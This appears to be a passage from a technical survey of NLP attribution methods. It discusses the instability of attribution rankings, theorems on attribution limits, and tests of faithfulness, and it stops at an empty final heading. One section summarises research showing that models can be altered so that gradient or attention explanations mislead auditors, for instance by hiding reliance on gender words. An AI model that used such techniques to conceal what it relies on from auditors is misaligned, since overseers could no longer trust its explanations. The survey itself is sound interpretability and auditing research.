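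This is probably because their prediction test fits a new regression for each output, which can reverse a method's ranking if that improves accuracy. If the two methods rank words in a similar order for some outputs and in roughly the opposite order for others, the correlations average out near zero while the predictions stay accurate. The two rankings would then share information about the documents, but for some outputs the words ranked most important by one method would be ranked least important by the other.

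## Why one method's ranking is unstable

Using a single explanation method avoids conflicting heat maps, but the method's ranking can still change when someone rewords the text or retrains the model. The model's owner can also deliberately alter the model so that its explanations mislead.

### Rewording the text

If someone replaces "best" with "finest" in the film review, or misspells "unpredictable", a reader would expect much the same heat map. Early robustness tests checked only whether similar inputs got similar explanations. Later tests make this comparison only when the model's outputs are also similar, because otherwise the model itself may have reacted to the change.

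Lyu and colleagues reject even the later version as a measure of faithfulness, because a model can reach the same answer from different evidence. They imagine two pictures of cats that differ only in fur length. A classifier could recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, with similar confidence, so accurate explanations of the two predictions would differ.

The same can happen with text. Suppose the film classifier's logit equals the strength of the strongest word of praise, $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

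| Words of praise and their strengths | Logit | Gradient for "best" or "finest" | Gradient for "unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "best" 2.0, "unpredictable" 1.9 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| "finest" 1.8, "unpredictable" 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |

Substituting the synonym lowers the logit by only 0.1 but moves all the credit to another word. Both explanations are correct because the classifier did switch to different evidence.

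In other cases the method causes the instability. For example, a misspelling of "unpredictable" may split the word into more tokens and so inflate its summed gradient norm. An unstable heat map doesn't show which cause is responsible. Stability is also little evidence that a method works, since a method that always shaded the first word of a text would be stable without explaining anything.

Lyu and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which texts a model represents as similar. Two synonyms that look interchangeable to a person may have quite different representations inside the model. Adding a little noise to the embeddings instead may produce vectors that match no word. They also cite experiments by Ju and colleagues in which models gave the same label to sentences of similar meaning but used different reasoning. Lyu and colleagues still see some value in stability, because explanations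 are easier to understand when they don't change unpredictably.

### Retraining the model

Many models can be equally accurate and work differently inside. This is the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(\theta)$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ are the best parameters, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

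$$R_\epsilon=\{\theta : L(\theta)\le L(\theta^*)+\epsilon\}$$

A small classifier shows how training leads to one member of this set. Let the logit be $ax_1+bx_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for "best" and "unpredictable", and suppose the two words always appear together in the training data with the same strength, so that $x_1=x_2$. Only the sum $a+b$ then affects the predictions, and suppose a sum of 2 fits the data best. Because the error has the same slope with respect to $a$ and $b$, each training step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

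| | Starting weights $(a,b)$ | Trained weights $(a,b)$ | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (0.3, −0.1) | (1.2, 0.8) | "best" |
| Run 2 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.8, 1.2) | "unpredictable" |

The two runs make identical predictions on all the training data, and only the random starting weights determine which word ranks first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the models differ in the way the rankings suggest. On a new review containing only "best", their logits would be 1.2 and 0.8. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list but work in different ways. They therefore reject the requirement that models with identical outputs have identical explanations.

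Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured the effect of retraining on real classifiers. They trained a classifier twice for each combination of four pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets of film reviews, financial headlines and biographies. The two runs differed only in the random starting values of the new layers added on top of the pretrained model. The runs agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of predictions.

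For texts on which the runs agreed, the researchers compared the top quarter of the tokens in each ranking. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One review describes a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both runs correctly classified it as positive. The plain gradient ranked "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" as the top six tokens in one run, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly" in the other. The two sets share two of their ten distinct tokens, so $J$ is 0.2. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would give about 0.14.

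Results were better for most other texts. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations. Its last column compares a trained classifier with a copy whose added layers have random, untrained values.

| Method | Two trained runs | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

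Jaccard similarity makes the disagreement look larger than it is. A value of 0.56 means that the two sets share about 72 per cent of their tokens, and 0.68 means about 81 per cent. Most of the highlighted words are still highlighted after retraining, though the average similarity for individual combinations of model, dataset and method ranged from 0.35 to 0.82.

The last column is more worrying because, for the gradient norm, removing everything the added layers had learned changed the top tokens no more than retraining did. Much of the agreement between trained runs may therefore come from the pretrained model they share rather than from the task. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the untrained copy kept the first run's version of the pretrained model, and training may have adjusted up to two layers of it. Still, the same change altered Kernel SHAP's top tokens much more.

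Some of Kernel SHAP's variation between runs is probably sampling noise. Zafar and colleagues used a little over 2,000 altered texts per explanation. With that many, Yang and colleagues still found large differences between two explanations of the same model. The plain gradient involves no random sampling, so the differences between its explanations must come from the models.

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause, since a review often contains several words that support the same label. If so, scoring larger units should help, because redundant words in the same sentence would no longer be ranked against each other. *More Than Words* (2021) tested this by ranking sentences. For 53 per cent of IMDB reviews, SHAP gave the same top quarter of sentences in two training runs of BERT. Sentence rankings were more stable than token rankings in 8 of 12 comparisons, but less stable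 on a dataset of Wikipedia comments. A sentence ranking is also less informative, because it can't show which word in the sentence was the shortcut.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that retraining sets a limit on what any ranking can achieve. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties:

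- **Faithful.** The ranking places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model $f$ that training might produce.
- **Complete.** For every pair of features, the ranking places one above the other. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

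The two runs of the tiny classifier illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put either "best" or "unpredictable" first. If a stable ranking puts "best" first, it does so for both runs. But "unpredictable" has the higher score in run 2, 1.2 against 0.8, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Likewise, a stable ranking that puts "unpredictable" first is not faithful to the model from run 1. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with the proof-checking software Lean.

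The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that equally good models disagree about which features matter more. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often equally good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is unavoidable when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the statistics of the data unchanged. Training is then equally likely to rank either feature higher.

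Words are seldom interchangeable in this strict sense. "Best" and "comedy" may often occur together, but one expresses an opinion and the other names a genre. If one feature matters more on average, the chance that a newly trained model reverses the usual order is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference between the two scores across training runs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50 per cent when $\mu$ is zero, 16 per cent when $\mu$ equals $\sigma$, and 2 per cent when it is twice $\sigma$. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make a ranking unstable. In a dataset from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of columns had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but their order was stable across training runs because one column in each pair was clearly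 more important.

The formal result is about importance averaged over a whole dataset, while a heat map explains one text. But the same proof applies to a single text if two models rank two of its words in opposite orders.

### Tests on language

Most of the experiments by Caraker and colleagues use data tables and decision trees. For language, they made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention weights, as a stand-in for different training runs. They scored each token in ten sentences by the average attention it received, then checked whether neighbouring tokens swapped order by score between variants. Of 59 neighbouring pairs, 88 per cent swapped in more than 10 per cent of comparisons. "Not" and "bad" swapped in 40 per cent of comparisons, and "extremely" and "poor" in 50 per cent.

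The researchers also fine-tuned DistilBERT on 2,000 sentences from SST-2 with five random seeds, which is much closer to what developers do. Only 14.5 per cent of pairs then passed the same threshold, whether training lasted one round or three. The average rank correlation between models was 0.956 after one round, compared with 0.637 for the noisy variants.

The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary retraining. The researchers estimate that fine-tuning changed the weights by around 0.001, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02. They describe the noisy variants as representing the full Rashomon set but report no accuracy for them, so it is unclear whether these variants work as well as the original.

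The 14.5 per cent figure is uncertain too. With five models, a pair passes the threshold as soon as one model orders it differently, so all five agreed on the other 85.5 per cent of pairs. But a flip that happens in one run out of ten can easily fail to appear in five runs. Also, 14.5 per cent of 59 pairs is not a whole number, so the two tests must have used somewhat different sets of pairs. And because every run began from the same pretrained weights, the test gives little evidence about models trained separately from scratch.

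Attention weights are disputed as explanations, and the theorem's more detailed results about decision trees do not apply to them. Caraker and colleagues call the language test preliminary evidence, not an extension of the theorem.

They also trained 50 decision-tree models to classify newsgroup posts from word counts. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60 per cent of posts, and the top three words in 91 per cent. When importance was averaged over the whole dataset, however, only two pairs of words switched order more than 10 per cent of the time. Few words were strongly correlated, so explanations of single texts can be unstable even where the correlations that the theorem relies on are rare.

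### Averaging over models and allowing ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. The variance of the average is $1/M$ of the variance for one model, so clear differences become more reliable, while interchangeable features move towards equal scores. To decide which pairs count as tied, they calculate

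$$Z=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar\varphi_j$ and $\bar\varphi_k$ are the averages and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. A $Z$ below 1.96 means that the order is unreliable. For example, if "best" outscores "unpredictable" by 0.1 on average, with $s=0.5$, then $Z$ is 1 for 25 models and 2 for 100 models. A tie can therefore mean that two words really are equally important on average, or only that there were too few models to separate them.

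Some pairs of features keep a stable order only when the rankings are averaged over many models. In a dataset on breast cancer, two measurements of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 45 per cent of the time for single models and 30 per cent of the time for averages of 25. The researchers report no flips for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so those averages probably all used the same models. By their formula, bringing the rate down to 5 per cent would take about 120 models. Training that many is easy for small decision trees but infeasible for large language models trained from scratch.

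*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* responds to the Rashomon effect differently. Before training starts, it fixes the list of concepts, the meaning of an absent token and the way contributions add up. Explanations from different runs then use the same terms, which makes them easier to compare. The scores can still differ because each run learns its own parameters.

### Altering a model so that its explanations mislead

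Besides the accidental changes that retraining causes, a model's owner could change its explanations on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that someone can alter a model so that its gradients highlight irrelevant words, such as "the", without affecting its predictions. They demonstrated this for text classification, natural language inference and question answering. The alteration distorted both heat maps and the results of input reduction, which deletes the least important words one by one.

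This is possible because real words are isolated points in embedding space. Two models can give the same output for every real text and still have completely different slopes at those points. The software computes the slopes correctly in both cases.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), by Pruthi and colleagues, reports a similar result for attention. The researchers trained models that gave very little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to make predictions. An auditor who trusted the attention weights would conclude that gender played no part. In one setting, people found the misleading attention maps more believable. This is stronger evidence against using attention as an explanation than Jain and Wallace's experiment, because the model itself produces the misleading weights.

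Methods that only delete words are not immune. Zafar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others that fooled LIME and SHAP.

### Auditing a single deployed model

An auditor usually has to judge one particular model. Its weights are fixed, so a method without random sampling gives the same ranking every time. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the instability arises when someone retrains the model or compares it with others. They nevertheless describe the outcome of a SHAP-based discrimination audit as a coin flip when features are correlated. That description fits the training process, before anyone knows which model it will produce, but not an audit of a model that a bank already uses.

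For this auditor, the best response to the theorem is to give up stability across models and accept an explanation of one model only. If the deployed model relies heavily on "he" and 25 other models mostly rely on a correlated word, an average over those 25 will understate the deployed model's reliance on "he". Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting the single model's scores, with a warning about instability, for debugging a deployed model.

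If two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same model put "best" and "comedy" in different orders, the auditor should also report a tie until more samples separate them. Drawing more samples means running the model more times, but not retraining it.

A distribution over several trained models matters when a conclusion is meant to apply beyond one model. A researcher who claims that certain words generally reveal a reviewer's opinion needs to know whether the explanation holds for other models. So does a bank that regularly retrains its model and tells rejected applicants what to improve. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated income columns and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model was used. Each reason could be accurate for its model, but an applicant who acted on it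 might find that the next model gave more weight to something else.

None of these replies protects an auditor from deliberate alteration, the most serious of the three problems if the model's owner has something to hide. An altered model can produce the same misleading heat map every time, so a stable heat map doesn't rule out alteration, and examining other models doesn't show what the owner did to this one. The auditor has to test the model's behaviour directly, for instance by swapping "he" and "she" in many applications and comparing the decisions. This test covers only the words the auditor thinks to change, and a model that ignores pronouns may still infer gender from a first name or a former job title.

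## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A direct test of whether an explanation is faithful has to compare it with what the model does, because methods can agree and a heat map can be stable even when the explanation is wrong. Most such tests delete the highlighted words and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two most common scores, with the ERASER benchmark. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x_{\setminus k}$ the text without its $k$ top-ranked tokens, and $x_{[k]}$ the text with only those tokens. The researcher chooses a set $K$ of values for $k$ and averages over them:

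$$\text{Comp}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\big]\qquad \text{Suff}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x)-f(x_{[k]})\big]$$

As before, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

Suppose one method ranks "best" and "unpredictable" highest in the film review, while another puts "comedy" first and "best" second. The full review has a probability of 0.91, and the classifier gives these probabilities for the altered texts:

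| Tokens | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| "best", "unpredictable" | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| "comedy" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "comedy", "best" | 0.79 | 0.87 |

With $K=\{1,2\}$, the ranking that starts with "best" has a comprehensiveness of (0.09 + 0.36)/2, or 0.225, and a sufficiency of (0.07 + 0.02)/2, or 0.045. The ranking that starts with "comedy" gets 0.065 and 0.175, which is worse on both.

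Papers choose $K$ differently. For sufficiency, Hase and colleagues keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, while Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every number of tokens from none to all. Scores from two papers may therefore be on different scales even for the same model and data.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the general form. It deletes all $N$ tokens one at a time in some order and averages the fall in output:

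$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without the first $i$ tokens in that order. Removing the highest-ranked tokens first gives comprehensiveness. Sufficiency comes from removing the lowest-ranked tokens first, which leaves the highest-ranked ones.

### Searching for the best score

A deletion score rests on the assumption that a word matters exactly as much as deleting it changes the output. Leave-one-out rests on the same assumption, so it has an advantage on the test. Zhou and Shah proved that leave-one-out is the best possible method on two related tests. The first measures how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. The second measures the correlation between the words' scores and the drop in the output when each word is deleted alone, and leave-one-out always gets a perfect 1 on it.

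Some researchers build the assumption into their definition of faithfulness. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, the abstract of a 2023 talk at NeurIPS, calls an explanation faithful if its scores indicate how much the output changes when each feature is ablated. Leave-one-out is faithful by this definition, even when it gives a score of zero to each of two redundant words of praise.

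Comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete several words together, so leave-one-out is no longer optimal. But a program can look for the ranking that maximizes them. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, and extends each by one word at a time. They tested it on a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
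|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

A search that kept only one partial ranking still beat LIME, and took 0.38 seconds per sentence instead of 4.75. So if these two scores measured faithfulness, the other methods would be unnecessary.

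Zhou and Shah largely accept that conclusion and recommend the search as an explanation method. They found little sign that it exploits quirks of the scores. Its rankings stayed ahead even after they added noise. The rankings also did best on a test that the search had not optimized, the share of words one must delete to change the label (25.2 per cent, against 28.1 for LIME).

Their experiments with planted evidence are less favourable to direct search. They randomized the labels of the reviews, then inserted or replaced words so that only those words revealed the label. Direct search had the highest precision, or tied for it, in only three of six settings. When a sentence revealed the label in both classes, even the gradient norm did better, at 0.70 against 0.67, although it had come last among the real methods on deletion. This test is also imperfect, since a model may need only some of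 the planted words. Still, the ranking with the best deletion score evidently does not always come closest to the evidence a model uses.

Some newer methods use a deletion test to build the explanation itself. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a model's classification of a text by comparing the model's internal activations on that text with its activations on texts from other classes. It makes many candidate heat maps, runs a deletion test on each, discards those that score below a threshold, and averages the rest. The averaged map is then also evaluated by deletion. On Amazon reviews it scored 0.703, and the next best method scored 0.560. Some of that lead may come from the selection step, which no competitor had.

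### Why scores differ between models

Researchers also use deletion scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven papers at leading conferences that did this, and showed that the comparison can fail even for perfect explanations. Their examples are four small models with four inputs, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Every model outputs 1 when all four are present. An exhaustive search over the orders of deletion gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any explanation could get:

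| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the two linear models, the true contributions are the weights. A perfect ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other. The scores differ only because the second model concentrates its weight on a single input. In the model with "or", deleting one of two redundant inputs doesn't change the output, which lowers the score of even the best ranking.

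Real classifiers vary as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore excellent for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

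For both linear models, the true ranking now gets a comprehensiveness of 1.

Finding the exact limits takes $N!$ runs of the model, which is feasible only for very short texts. Beam search takes about $BN^2$ runs, where $B$ is the number of partial orders it keeps. With $B=5$, a 100-token text took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. For models trained on news articles, the limits stabilized only at $B=1{,}000$.

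Rescaling changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. On the news articles, Kendall's tau between the comprehensiveness rankings before and after rescaling was only 0.25 for models, but 0.90 for methods within a model. Comparisons of methods on a single model, such as those in earlier sections, are therefore fairly safe without rescaling. Rescaling doesn't remove the circularity, however. The upper limit comes from a search for the best deletion score, so a score of 1 means only that a ranking matches the result of that search.

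### Removing words and retraining

Deletion tests also suffer from the out-of-distribution problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It ranks the inputs of every training and test example, replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one does.

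In one experiment on image classifiers, five networks were trained for each setting. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on such images still reached 63.53 per cent, so more than four-fifths of the original fall was due to the unfamiliar images rather than the missing information.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative gradients at each ReLU) all did worse than a random ranking. Squaring their scores lifted them slightly above random. Like a norm, squaring treats strong evidence against a class as important, so part of the failure seems to come from how the researchers handled signs. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better than using the raw or squared scores.

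ROAR can underrate a faithful explanation when the input contains redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful explanation might highlight only "great". After that word is removed, the retrained model can learn from "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, explains the new model, and repeats until every token is masked.

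They summarize the result as an area. If $b_i$ is the performance after masking a random share $r_i$ of the tokens, $p_i$ the performance after masking the same share by rank, and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked, then

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

A ranking no better than chance scores 0 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the model's performance fell at once to its level on fully masked text. The table gives some of the results. The bAbI tasks are artificial questions about short stories.

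| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best on every model and dataset. On natural language inference (SNLI), integrated gradients were the best of the methods tested on RoBERTa but worse than chance on the LSTM. They also take about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which the results rarely justify. Attention did well on most datasets, contrary to much of the earlier criticism. Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure faithfulness for their own model and task.

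Masking can also leak the label. If an explanation leads the researcher to mask "bad" in negative reviews only, the new model can infer from any remaining "bad" that the review is positive. This can reportedly make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

The most serious objection is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose the film classifier relies on "comedy", and a faithful explanation identifies that word. Once the word is removed, a new classifier learns to use "best" and is just as accurate, so the explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues concede that the two models differ, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Recalculating the importance scores in each round deals with redundancy, but the scores in every later round explain a new model. Madsen and colleagues accept that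 their test evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model, which makes it of little use to an auditor.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, make the objection precise with an example in which an input has two features and the label equals the first. If a model relies on the second feature and an explanation truthfully reports this, ROAR removes the second feature, and the label can still be read from the first. A procedure that ignores the model and always removes the first feature gets a perfect score, because ROAR rewards removing whatever predicts the label, whether or not the model used it.

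They also blurred heat maps of images, which cannot add any information about the model, but blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The reason is probably the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71 per cent after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28 per cent after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Nobody seems to have run this check on text, where the equivalent would be to spread each word's score over its neighbours. A method that highlights whole phrases might well score better for the same reason.

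*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive masking but drops the retraining by using a model that has already learned to handle masked text. Planting shortcuts avoids deletion altogether, but it tests explanations only on evidence that a researcher knows how to plant.

### Checks that an explanation should pass

Some tests are easier to run but can only rule an explanation out. If a heat map describes what a model learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this layer by layer and found that guided backpropagation kept producing nearly the same picture of the input. On text, the gradient norm also changed little when Zafar and colleagues swapped in untrained task-specific layers, although they left most of the pretrained network in place.

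A heat map for "positive" should also differ from one for "negative". Han and colleagues ranked the words of each text for the predicted class and again for another class, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Raw attention and attention rollout had a tau of 1.00 on all four datasets, because a model computes its attention weights without reference to any class. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation that covers only part of the network scored between 0.86 and 0.96, and six methods stayed below 0.05.

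A good method can fail the class check. In a two-class classifier, words that raise one logit often lower the other by about as much. When this happens, the gradient norm, which did well with planted tokens in BERT, ranks words nearly the same for both classes because it ignores signs. Its failure still indicates that its scores don't show which class a word supports.

Passing the test proves little, since a random ranking would also pass. Two methods based on the gradients of attention weights passed on every dataset but then did worst on deletion. On Amazon reviews, deleting the top-ranked words first gave one of them an AOPC of 0.054, compared with 0.424 for raw attention. Deleting its lowest-ranked words first gave 0.707, so its ranking in reverse would have slightly beaten the winning method's 0.703. Han and colleagues do not comment on this, but the most likely explanation is that the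 scores had the wrong sign. Reporting both orders of deletion, as they did, makes such a mistake visible.

Researchers can test a metric in the same spirit, by giving it explanations that should fail. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break up a language model's internal activations into a few active "features" at a time, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained ones with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The table gives the headline results:

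| Test | Trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features, judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" overstates the randomness, however, because the directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting values fell to 0.8, which leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change. Versions with completely frozen directions or input weights did much worse at reproducing activations, scoring 0.58 and 0.60, and somewhat worse at editing. They came close only at detecting concepts, where a dictionary of 70,000 features is likely to contain a suitable one by chance. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the metrics, not sparse autoencoders as such.

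In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the metrics of the standard benchmark. Scores on a sound metric should improve as training proceeds, stay about the same when the test is repeated, and agree with the known answer in artificial data. Scores on two metrics got worse during training in some settings, so a researcher using them would have preferred an autoencoder that had learned less. One of the two also varied by 23 per cent between runs on the same autoencoder. Both metrics measure the damage from switching off the highest-ranked features, much as comprehensiveness does with words.

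### What complete and linear methods can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on how much anyone can infer from attribution scores, however carefully the scores are tested. They consider methods that are complete, in the sense used for integrated gradients, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

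The theorem also needs assumptions about the model and the question. The model must come from a class flexible enough to bend near the input without changing elsewhere, which neural networks easily satisfy. And the question must concern how the output responds when a feature changes near the input, for instance whether raising it would raise or lower the output. A person who sees only the scores must then choose between two such hypotheses by some rule. For any rule, in the worst case,

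$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of accepting a hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, so scores with that sum need not be any better than guessing.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

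$$f_A(x)=x\qquad f_B(x)=\min(3x,\;2-x)$$

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, a difference the score cannot show. For models with many features, the proof uses linearity to add such one-feature pieces together while keeping their scores separate.

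The plain gradient does distinguish the two models, with slopes of 1 and −1. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, a developer who wants to know what happens without "best" would delete the word and run the model again.

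The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that every rule for reading the scores will fail on some models. It doesn't establish how common such models are among those that people train. A score of 1 still correctly describes the change from the baseline in both models, and the error comes only from using it to answer a different question.

### Whether explanations help people

ERASER also includes words that annotators marked as reasons for a label. Many papers report how well a heat map overlaps with these words, which measures the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

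*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's utility from its faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people reach a goal, such as predicting what a model will do or finding its faults. User studies can measure this directly by checking people's predictions against the model's answers and the faults they find against planted ones, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

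Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. LIME clearly helped with tabular data, but the study found no clear benefit for text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that a heat map may not help users catch mistakes.

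Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on artefacts they had added. The explanation methods were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated that a normal model relied on an artefact when it did not. The study used images. A planted word is easier to notice than a blur, but a text classifier's reliance on review length or on the overlap between two sentences would be about as hard for a developer to detect.

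*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared kinds of explanation by giving 85 health practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the advice, and adding heat maps reduced this overreliance. Edin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an incorrect explanation can lead a physician to an incorrect diagnosis.

A user study cannot replace a test of faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, the shading helped users even though it had no connection to the model's computation. A faithful heat map may also be too diffuse to be useful. A developer looking for shortcuts in a model could reasonably prioritize usefulness, but an auditor who must say why a particular applicant was rejected needs an explanation that is also faithful.

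### Choosing among the tests

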